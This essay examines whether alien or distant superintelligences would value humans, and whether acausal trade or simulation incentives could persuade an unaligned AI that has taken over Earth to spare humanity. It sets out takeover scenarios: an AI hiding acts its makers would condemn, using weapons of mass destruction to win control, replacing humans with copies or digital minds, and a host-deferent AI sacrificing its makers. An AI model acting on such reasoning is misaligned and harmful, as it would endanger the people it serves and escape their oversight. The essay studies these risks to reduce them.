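A machine that kept humans because we were useful could stop once we no longer were. Concern for our own sake would last longer, because it would not depend on what we could provide. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal. If it is right, intelligence alone would not make a machine care about us in this way.

The usual argument for the thesis treats intelligence as skill at prediction and planning. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate, and with the scoring reversed, the same search would find moves that lose as fast as possible. Improving the search would help with either goal. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and which ones actually exist depends on how they come about. Concern for weaker beings might still be common among old machines if capable minds discover moral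 truths and act on them, if similar histories produce similar values, or if competition favours minds that cooperate.

### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

If there are moral truths, and one is that the suffering of any creature matters, a superintelligence might well discover it. But it would also have to care about that suffering. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids and go on eating them. Similarly, a machine could predict which of its acts we would condemn and use that knowledge only to hide them.

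Some philosophers would reply that this machine knows only what people call wrong. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it, a view called motivational internalism. If they are right, the machine has never made a moral judgement, because it has no such motivation. But it could still design spacecraft and outplan its rivals, since neither task requires moral judgement. Intelligence would therefore not guarantee moral knowledge.

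Followers of Immanuel Kant make a stronger claim, that an agent who acts for reasons is committed to respecting others who do. That would protect humans, though it would give most animals less protection. A machine that ignored this commitment might be inconsistent, but people achieve a great deal despite holding inconsistent principles, and presumably machines could too.

A mind that can revise its highest goals seems more open to moral argument, but it would judge any revision by the standards it already had, and most goals give a mind some reason to resist changing them. A machine that started out indifferent to us would need some existing motive that could lead it to care about us, such as a preference for rules that treat everyone alike.

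In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom uses the silence as evidence about alien morality. Utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering wherever they occur. He argues that if old machines were utilitarians, they ought to have settled the Earth or intervened here. Animals have probably suffered on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody seems to have stopped it. Vallstrom infers that utilitarianism is probably mistaken, assuming that old civilisations or machines exist and have developed morally.

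That assumption is doubtful, since the silence may only mean that nobody is within reach. But the argument counts against the most hopeful view, that machines are common and close by, and act on a duty to relieve suffering everywhere.

### Values from a similar past

Machines might also inherit values from their makers, and species that build computers may have much in common. For example, they probably all had to share knowledge and deal with cheats. But similar values don't necessarily include concern for us. Nationalists from two countries both value loyalty to their own country, and may go to war with each other because of it. If alien engineers managed to build a machine that put their own species first, it would have the kind of loyalty many people want from AI built on Earth, but we would be outsiders to it.

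A similar past therefore helps us only if it tends to widen concern for others. Vallstrom thinks it does, arguing that over the last few hundred years humans seem to have become less violent, less sexist and racist, and less inclined to disregard other species. He cites homicide records going back to 1525, and surveys in which fewer people in many countries now object to having homosexual neighbours.

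The same period also produced factory farming, and humans now kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. Concern has perhaps grown most for people who could vote, strike or fight back, and least for creatures that can't. This record also covers only one species over a few centuries, and a machine could have changed a great deal in a billion years.

### Cooperation as an adaptation

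Vallstrom's main argument treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation, and it doesn't depend on moral truths or on machines sharing our history. In his example, four equally able foragers search separate areas. Two come from a cooperative line and two from a callous one, and by chance one of each pair finds plenty while the other finds nothing. The lucky cooperator shares and both cooperators survive, but the callous forager who found nothing starves. When the luck later reverses, the cooperator who received food repays it, while the surviving callous forager has nobody to ask. Such runs of bad luck are realistic, since Hadza big-game hunters in Tanzania succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

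Sharing makes sense here because each additional unit of resources brings less benefit than the last. Vallstrom uses a strict definition of diminishing returns, in which the benefit must eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources. A square root fails this test, since a hundred times the resources would still bring ten times the benefit. Logarithmic returns meet the definition, and under them going from one star to ten is worth as much as going from 10 billion stars to 100 billion.

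Vallstrom argues that machines that evolve would be under the same pressure to cooperate as animals are, and that the pressure would grow as they became richer, because giving would be a smaller sacrifice. He adds that they would have little reason to colonise a whole galaxy. As evidence, he cites findings that human life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and that rich countries gain little well-being from using more materials. In some experiments, people who divide a sum of money offer the other player a smaller share when the sum is larger. He takes this to support his view, because any given sum matters less to someone who is already rich.

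Human well-being levels off because human appetites are limited, but a machine that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would gain as much from the billionth star as from the first. Even with logarithmic returns, each new star would add something, so a machine with no better option might keep expanding. Vallstrom's explanation of the silence therefore requires machines that both gain little from expansion and care about the damage it does.

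Like any explanation based on what aliens want, this one works only if nearly all of them want the same thing. Vallstrom argues that pressure to cooperate acts on all of them, but it acts only on machines that vary, reproduce and compete. A machine that copied itself without errors and had no neighbours would not face that pressure. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, an expanding civilisation may go hundreds of millions of years without meeting another.

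### Those who can offer nothing

The foragers share with others who may later return the favour, but humans could do very little for an old machine. Vallstrom expects such machines to get "more or less no benefit" from contacting us. He thinks one would probably help if another old civilisation or machine asked it to and helping were easy. But he doesn't expect old machines to intervene in everything, and says we probably wouldn't blame them for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals. So his machines could cooperate thoroughly with one another and still not help us.

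Humans often help those who can't return the help, perhaps because our ancestors had no easy way to tell who could. Suppose helping someone uses one unit of resources and brings back three if the recipient is a peer who can return the help, as nine in ten are. Someone who helps ten recipients without checking gets back 27 units and uses 10, for a net gain of 17. If they first identify the nine peers and help only them, they get back 27 and use 9, for a net gain of 18 minus whatever the ten checks use. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if each check uses less than 0.1 units.

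A superintelligence could presumably see at once that humans are not its peers, so it would not need a general habit of kindness. Vallstrom allows that an AI's solution to a cooperation problem could be "more discerning" than a biological one, which in this case would be bad for us.

The concern could still be real. Parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread, but parents love their children for the children's own sake. Machines might have acquired a general kindness early on, when they were less discerning, and kept it because they valued it. Kindness to the weak might also show peers that a machine can be trusted. Vallstrom notes that considerateness seems to be a sign of cooperativeness in humans. If machines could read one another's code, only real concern would be convincing, but machines light years apart would find it hard to check one another's code.

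Even weak concern might be enough to save us. If a machine controlled 100 billion stars, leaving ours alone would mean giving up a hundred-billionth of what it had. But if it gave our interests no weight at all, it might take our star anyway.

### Five norms for any mind

One proposal lists five norms that minds with different origins might share, if they came to share any. These norms would suit reflective, cooperative minds with preferences about the wider universe. In the table below, a moral patient is any being whose welfare matters morally.

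| Norm | What it requires | What it would do for humans | What it would do for other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Keep a true picture of the world and avoid self-deception | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Impartiality | Give some weight to every moral patient, and more weight to larger numbers | Count us, perhaps as a small minority | Count those that can suffer, which probably outnumber us |
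| Reducing extreme suffering | Put relief of severe suffering ahead of gains in mild pleasure | Protect us from torture more than from a painless death | Perhaps favour large interventions in nature |
| Cooperation | Seek efficient compromises with peers whose choices are linked to one's own | Little, unless we count as peers | Almost nothing |
| Caution | Prefer reversible choices and avoid destroying value permanently | Protect us from extinction, if our survival has value | Protect species more than individuals |

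The case for the list is that any rational agent uncertain about a large universe would find these norms useful. That is plausible for accurate beliefs, cooperation and caution. But a rational agent could bargain successfully with its peers while giving no weight to a pig, which has nothing to bargain with. Impartiality and reducing suffering would be useful to such an agent only if enough of its peers already cared about them. In Oesterheld's example, a machine that loves art relieves suffering only because a distant machine cares about it.

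A machine's caution is probably the best protection humans have. Nobody can undo an extinction, so a cautious machine would have a reason to leave us alone even before it had decided what we are worth. But it might also step in to stop us if it thought we were about to do something irreversible ourselves, such as build a dangerous superintelligence.

### When impartial concern counts against us

A machine could give human interests full weight and still decide against us. If it counted the suffering of farm animals equally with similar human suffering, it might shut down our farms. If it put preventing severe suffering above everything else, it might prefer a painless end to all life on Earth, because no amount of happiness could make up for continued suffering. The proposed norm is less extreme, since it only gives severe suffering greater weight.

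Machine intelligences could also favor digital minds over us. In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Chakrabarti suggests that AI systems capable of more extreme pleasure and pain than we are might have a moral claim equal to ours or greater. Chakrabarti also asks whether there would be any impartial objection to a world run by thoughtful AI systems with no people in it. One possible objection is that such a world would have no art, but Chakrabarti can imagine machines with reasons to make their own.

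Digital minds could greatly outnumber humans. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a human brain uses about 20 watts. If digital minds needed as much power as brains do, that sunlight could support roughly a million of them for every person alive today. An impartial machine that wanted to maximise total happiness might therefore replace us, while an impartial machine that cared only about the welfare of beings who already exist would not have that reason to do so.

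Bostrom warns that it may be "objectionable and unwise" to care only about humans and other life on Earth, and compares this to personal selfishness. If his cosmic norms exist and are impartial, they would probably rule out careless harm to humans. But they would not necessarily require that we stay in charge of our planet, or that our survival come before the interests of many other minds.

### What language models chose

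Researchers can ask existing AI systems how they would weigh these interests, though they can't ask an alien machine. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 follow-up to the essay that proposed the five norms, tested whether language models would put cosmic norms ahead of human welfare if a written constitution encouraged them to. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence.

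The starting point was a 37-clause text modelled on a constitution published by the AI company Anthropic. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to every clause. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists them as a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a representative of Japan's Kyoto School of philosophy, and a representative of the cosmic host. Another model combined the amendments into two main versions, one based on a 10 per cent chance that the cosmic host and its norms exist and the other on a 90 per cent chance.

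Each model then faced 30 dilemmas, which other models had written using science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. It had to choose between helping humans, reducing suffering, and following cosmic norms. Most tests ran three times, first without a constitution and then with one in the prompt.

Without a constitution, Anthropic's Claude models mostly favoured humans, while OpenAI's GPT models mostly favoured reducing suffering. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, favoured humans in 53 per cent of its answers, reducing suffering in 40 per cent and cosmic norms in 7 per cent. Of the leading commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms most often, but only in 18 per cent of its answers. The 90 per cent constitution affected the models very differently.

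| Model | Change in the share of cosmic answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | up 17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | up 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | up 10 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | up 7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | up 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | down |

With only 30 dilemmas, a rise of 17 points is about five dilemmas and 3 points is about one, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but mostly toward reducing suffering. In one dilemma, about an engine that depended on the suffering of simulated beings, several models even abandoned cosmic norms when given the constitution, because it also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering.

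Gemini 3 Pro responded more strongly to a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies similar agents should adopt. Its cosmic answers rose by 25 points, which suggests it was reacting to more than cosmic vocabulary. However, this constitution also dropped the priority on preventing suffering, which could explain part of the rise.

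The models' tendency to favour human concerns was hard to remove. Almost every model ranked the cosmic answer last in most dilemmas. In a long conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host had conceded by about the 24th turn. Even Gemini tended to defend its most cosmic proposals by arguing that they would help our own civilisation survive.

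### What this can tell us about alien machines

These models learned from human writing, and their developers then trained them to behave in ways that people approve of, so their concern for humans is no evidence that intelligence produces such concern. Vallstrom similarly argues that language models that cooperate in experiments reflect the text they learned from. The dilemmas and constitutions also came largely from language models, and choosing an answer on a test is very different from giving up resources.

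Models of broadly similar ability, given the same constitution, ranked humans, suffering and cosmic norms differently, as we would expect if values depend more on training than on intelligence. This disagreement is slightly more informative about aliens than agreement would have been, because the models' training texts overlap heavily and we would have learned little from identical answers. None of these models is a superintelligence, so far more capable minds might still converge on the same values.

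Models' reports of their own values have the same problem, because they also come from human text and human training. *Is friendly AI an attractor* collected such reports from 22 models to see whether current training tends towards friendly values, and the results made its author more pessimistic.

A better test would use machines that had never learned from people. Vallstrom mentions AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go within 24 hours by playing against itself. Researchers could let artificial agents evolve in a simulated world with no human text, and include some weak agents that could never repay a favour. If the strong agents came to protect the weak ones across many worlds with different designs, even when no other agent could see them, that would be some evidence that evolved cooperation can lead to concern for beings like us.

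## Could distant intelligences give an AI built on Earth a reason to spare humans?

Suppose an AI built on Earth takes control of the planet and gives human interests no weight. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that humans could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. But if it treated us well, aliens who value species like ours might trade with it when its expansion reached them. A distant civilisation might also simulate AIs like it and reward those that spared their makers. An AI that couldn't rule out such rewards might leave us alone.

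The idea goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson posted a version on an internet message board. David Matolcsi (2024) worked it out in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi supposes that in some worlds humans solve the alignment problem: they learn to build a superintelligence that does what they intend. In this scenario, these humans come to control a large part of the universe and simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are accurate enough that a young AI can't tell it is in one. Whenever a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the humans watch what it does.

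To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before rewriting its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

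The AI has to commit itself to sparing humans while it is still unsure whether its world is real. Later it might control so many stars that nobody would plausibly bother to simulate them all, and conclude that its world was real, but by then it would already have made itself unable to harm us.

In general, sparing humans is worthwhile for such an AI if

*p* × *R* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that sparing us brings a reward, *R* is the size of the reward, and *C* is the expected cost. In Matolcsi's example, *R* is 10 planets. Sparing a simulated Earth costs nothing in the real universe, so *C* is one planet multiplied by the chance that the AI is not in a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare us whenever it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

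An AI that mainly wants to survive should be easier to persuade, because it has little use for an extra planet and a lot to lose if someone switches off the simulation. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50 per cent chance if it only spared humans, and give it at most a 25 per cent chance if it did neither.

### What sparing the Earth would cost

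In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that fraction of the energy to leave us our sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford, though that gives him no reason to pay.

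Humans probably couldn't pay for the sunlight themselves, so someone else would have to. Korhonen uses comparative advantage to argue that unequal civilisations can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars had replaced them. For us to be worth keeping as a trading partner, we would have to use our sunlight to produce more of what the AI values than it could produce with the same sunlight.

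An AI that spares humans may also give up more in raw materials than in sunlight. The Earth contains about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets, so an AI that needed metal and silicon would be giving up a large share of the best nearby supply.

The AI could lose far more if sparing humans delayed its expansion. The fastest way for it to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make the planet uninhabitable. By Ord's estimate, about three galaxies pass out of reach every year. If each has 100 billion stars, a year's delay would lose the AI 300 billion stars, far more than ten planets could make up for. Matolcsi also considers a larger loss. He estimates that if other expanding civilisations were 100 million light years away and taking territory in the meantime, a year's delay would deprive the AI of up to a hundred-millionth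 of everything it could reach.

The delay might be avoidable. Matolcsi suggests the AI could build its factories on Mars, or that it would need the time anyway to make sure its probes stayed loyal. If the AI is still delayed, he thinks the simulators should offer it more than it loses. He expects enough people would give up one part in ten million of humanity's future resources to save their families.

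### How often do humans win?

Soares argued in the comments on Matolcsi's essay that the simulations make no difference if the AI cares about the universe outside its own senses. An AI that wants paperclips, the standard example of a goal worthless to us, will compare how many it gets across all the worlds where it might exist. Its choice therefore depends on how much the humans who succeed can offer it, however many simulations they run. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideal reasoner, but would run the simulations anyway in case the first AI to take over reasons differently.

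Without the simulations, the proposal is a form of acausal trade between worlds where humans succeed and worlds where an AI wins. Suppose humans succeed in a fraction *q* of these worlds. The AI gives up an amount *C* in each world where it wins and receives something in return only in the worlds where humans succeed. For the trade to be worthwhile to the AI, what it receives in each of those worlds must exceed *C* × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

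| How often humans succeed | Payment to match the loss of one planet | Payment to match a loss of one hundred-millionth of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 planet | one part in 100 million |
| 1 time in 10 | 9 planets | one part in 11 million |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 999 planets | about one part in 100,000 |
| 1 time in a billion | about a billion planets | ten times everything they own |

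The amount in the second column is feasible in every row, since a single galaxy could supply a billion planets. The deal fails only if success is very rare and sparing us causes a delay.

Soares thinks success could be much rarer than our uncertainty suggests. Suppose we give humanity an even chance of success because we don't know whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is hard, people like us may fail in almost every world, and an AI that has already taken over has good evidence that it was hard. He considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If humanity was 75 even-odds quantum events away from success, the successful branches have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. At that ratio, people in those branches couldn't get us a single star even if they traded everything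 they had.

Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this conflicts with Soares's reasons for working on AI safety. Suppose his life's work lowers the risk of disaster by just one in ten billion. A small quantum event could have led his parents to have a different child, so a change that small can alter the outcome far more often than once in 4 × 10²² cases. Soares accepted that changes made 50 years ago could easily matter that much, but doubted that changes made in the last few years could. The argument sets a minimum for how often humans succeed, but Greenblatt acknowledged that this minimum, one in ten billion, is too low to compensate for a year's delay.

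More civilisations could offer the AI resources to spare us if we count those only roughly similar to ours. Soares replied that this larger group would also have many more doomed civilisations to rescue, so less of its help would reach us. Greenblatt would include aliens too, as members of a kind of insurance pool. He guesses that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources would be enough to stop it from killing us. Even if evolved life controls only a thousandth, he thinks rescuing us would take a fairly small share of its resources, which agrees with the third row of the table. Soares expects that members would have to contribute a lot to the pool because they would tend to fail together.

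After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares dropped one of his main objections, that distant rescuers couldn't tell which doomed civilisations really existed. He now accepts that they could find real ones by watching for evolved species in their own territory that are about to launch a dangerous AI. But he thinks the proposal then amounts to an AI selling humans to whichever aliens live nearby, who might want them for strange purposes. He advises people to expect "oblivion" after a misaligned AI takes over.

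Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Matolcsi quotes with approval, puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. That leaves real hope of survival, but he still thinks we should try hard to avoid a takeover. Matolcsi gives one reason a bargain might not prevent mass killing. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction to take control, because winning would be worth far more to it than the planets it would lose as a penalty for each death.

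### Where the bargain could fail

A distant buyer might accept records of humans in place of living people. Soares suggests that an AI could keep copies of its makers to sell to aliens, and that distant rescuers might recreate us in simulations without giving the AI anything. Matolcsi would offer an AI 10 planets for leaving people physically alive, but would still give it two if it killed everyone and ran copies of their minds. If the AI could earn the two planets without slowing its expansion, it would do better to take them than to accept 10 planets and a year's delay. The offer for sparing people would have to exceed the other by enough to make up for that delay, though scanning eight billion brains would take time too.

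A distant civilisation might also have better uses for its resources than saving humans. In Yudkowsky's story, someone who hopes to sell Arnault a cookie for $77 also needs him to be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. A civilisation that wants the universe to contain happy people can create them at home. Matolcsi admits that exchanging ten planets there for one here is a bad deal for anyone who just wants as much happiness as possible, so the civilisation must care whether these particular people survive. He expects some humans would make the trade because they don't want versions of their friends and children to die. Aliens have no friends here, so the strongest motive to save us would belong to people whose history was nearly the same as ours. On Soares's view, they are the least likely to have succeeded.

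Other parties might reward the AI for not sparing humans. If our AI wants paperclips, an AI in another world that wants staples might offer it two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples. Our AI should therefore compare the expected reward for sparing us with the best competing offer. One commenter adds that an AI that wins could simulate its younger self and reward it for ignoring humans. If AIs win more often than humans do, they would have more resources for such rewards. Matolcsi answers that an AI interested only in the planet's material won't give up more than one planet to get one, whereas some people would give up ten to save humanity. This is a good reply to bidders that only want the space we occupy, but it doesn't work against any that specifically want humans dead or want to do something to them.

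Humans also can't make binding promises on behalf of their descendants. Another commenter compares Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. He worries that once he and his friends are safe he will no longer see the point of paying, so he wants to commit himself now. But his future self could ignore that commitment, so it can't reassure an AI very much. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that anyone will pay, the offer has to be twice as large, which would be affordable in most rows of the table. It would be a more serious problem if nearly everyone refused after thinking about it carefully for a million years.

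Some readers advised Matolcsi to promise only to think about the scheme later, because acausal trade also makes threats possible. He rules out making threats himself and wants even an uncooperative AI to be glad that the simulators created it, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the AI doesn't treat the offer as blackmail and refuse on principle.

### Warning the neighbours

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025) proposes telling potential rescuers about us in advance. A misaligned AI might spread fastest by broadcasting radio signals that trick other civilisations into building a copy of it. The paper therefore argues that humanity should use its most powerful transmitters to warn listeners never to build or run anything described in a message from Earth unless they can confirm that no malicious AI controls the planet.

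The message would also set out a rule that aliens should favour AIs that had been kind to their makers. In return, humanity would promise to judge the aliens' own AIs by the same standard. An AI that expected to meet aliens would then have a practical reason to look after us. The proposal's other argument is that the warning would slow the AI's expansion, making a takeover slightly less valuable to it, so it would accept less risk to attempt one.

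Distant stars, including those in Andromeda, are the preferred targets for the warning because listeners there would have longer to prepare. If a ship followed the warning at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would reach Andromeda about 280,000 years after the message. The AI would also have to wait some five million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody there had heard.

Commenters doubted that anyone in Andromeda could receive the message. One asked what $50 million would buy, and whether the receiver would need an antenna the size of a solar system. A supporter answered that advanced civilisations would have larger receivers, but another critic wondered why they would spend resources building them. Andromeda is about 590,000 times as far away as Proxima Centauri, so a dish there would have to be about 590,000 times as wide to collect the same signal. If a 300-metre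 dish could just pick up the message at Proxima, one in Andromeda would have to be about 14 times as wide as the Earth. A beam aimed at one star would need much less power than a broadcast in all directions, but would reach far fewer listeners.

Timing is just as difficult, because civilisations at our stage may need the warning, but that stage may last only a couple of centuries. Older civilisations have presumably aligned their own AI or become machines, so they may not need our advice. Another critic feared that a less advanced species would learn from the message that artificial minds were possible, and then overtake us. The proposal's supporters reply that sending the message would cost very little, and that any society able to harm us has probably already detected life on Earth from its atmosphere.

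We also can't make aliens follow the rule about rewards, and we could keep our half of the promise only if we survived with enough power to reward somebody else's AI. The most plausible benefit doesn't depend on aliens. According to the proposal, the message would become part of the AI's training data and might make it take the possibility of alien observers more seriously. But publishing the idea on Earth would have much the same effect, without the risk of attracting attention.

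### Building a good cosmic citizen

Matolcsi hopes that distant minds will give an AI reasons to protect humans. Bostrom thinks we should build AI to respect what distant minds want. He argues that if a cosmic host exists and has norms, we should aim for a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest towards the host's other members. It could spend some of its resources on its own purposes, but the host's norms would determine how much. If other members were in conflict, it might act like a neutral country that delivers aid and proposes settlements.

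Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build a superintelligence because humans can do almost nothing for it. We know little about the host's norms, have little motivation to follow them, and can barely affect anything beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could carry out the host's wishes across a whole region that the host can't reach. But this gives the host a reason to want one only if it expects the superintelligence to make the region better by the host's standards, and it might prefer no superintelligence to a quarrelsome one.

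Bostrom infers that the host would dislike any delay that made it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses. In the first, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops to check its safety measures. This pause can't last long, because the rivals will catch up. In the second, governments impose a worldwide moratorium just before superintelligence becomes possible. He thinks this one is more likely to become permanent, because opinion might harden and the agencies enforcing it might gain influence. He considers the delay itself less important, since a century is negligible on a cosmic scale. But he adds that a host that cared about people alive today might mind a delay of even a few decades, because around 60 million people die every year.

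However, Bostrom says the host may prefer that we solve alignment before building superintelligence, rather than build it as fast as possible, if waiting doesn't greatly increase the risk of never building it. People would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which should make humans and machines that share their values easy to bargain with. A misaligned AI might want everything it could get. If failures of alignment produce many such machines with conflicting goals, the host has reason to hope that we solve alignment.

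But Bostrom also describes a case in which the host would want us to fail at aligning AI. Misaligned AIs might nearly always end up with the same goal, wherever they arise, and the host might consist mostly of them. It might then welcome another one, even if that AI had no use for humans. A superintelligence that deferred completely to such a host could sacrifice us and still be a good cosmic citizen.

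We might not be able to tell whether the AI had judged the host's wishes correctly, either, because nobody on Earth knows enough about the host's norms. Bostrom says that, in the limiting case, a superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. A machine that obedient might sacrifice its makers for the same reason. Bostrom's moral case for deference relies on much smaller sacrifices. He argues that a guest should follow house rules even if they seem odd, and that an immigrant should obey mildly harmful laws, but neither example suggests that they must defer when their lives are at stake.

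One compromise is to build an AI that protects humans whatever it concludes about the host, and defers to the host's norms only in deciding what to do with the rest of the universe. Bostrom might still object, because he warns against insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs. But leaving us the Earth and its sunlight would take very little from a host that could use everything else. Bostrom also suggests keeping resources in reserve until we know more about what the host wants. That is also a reason to keep humans alive, because an AI that killed us on a mistaken guess about the host's norms might be unable to bring us back.
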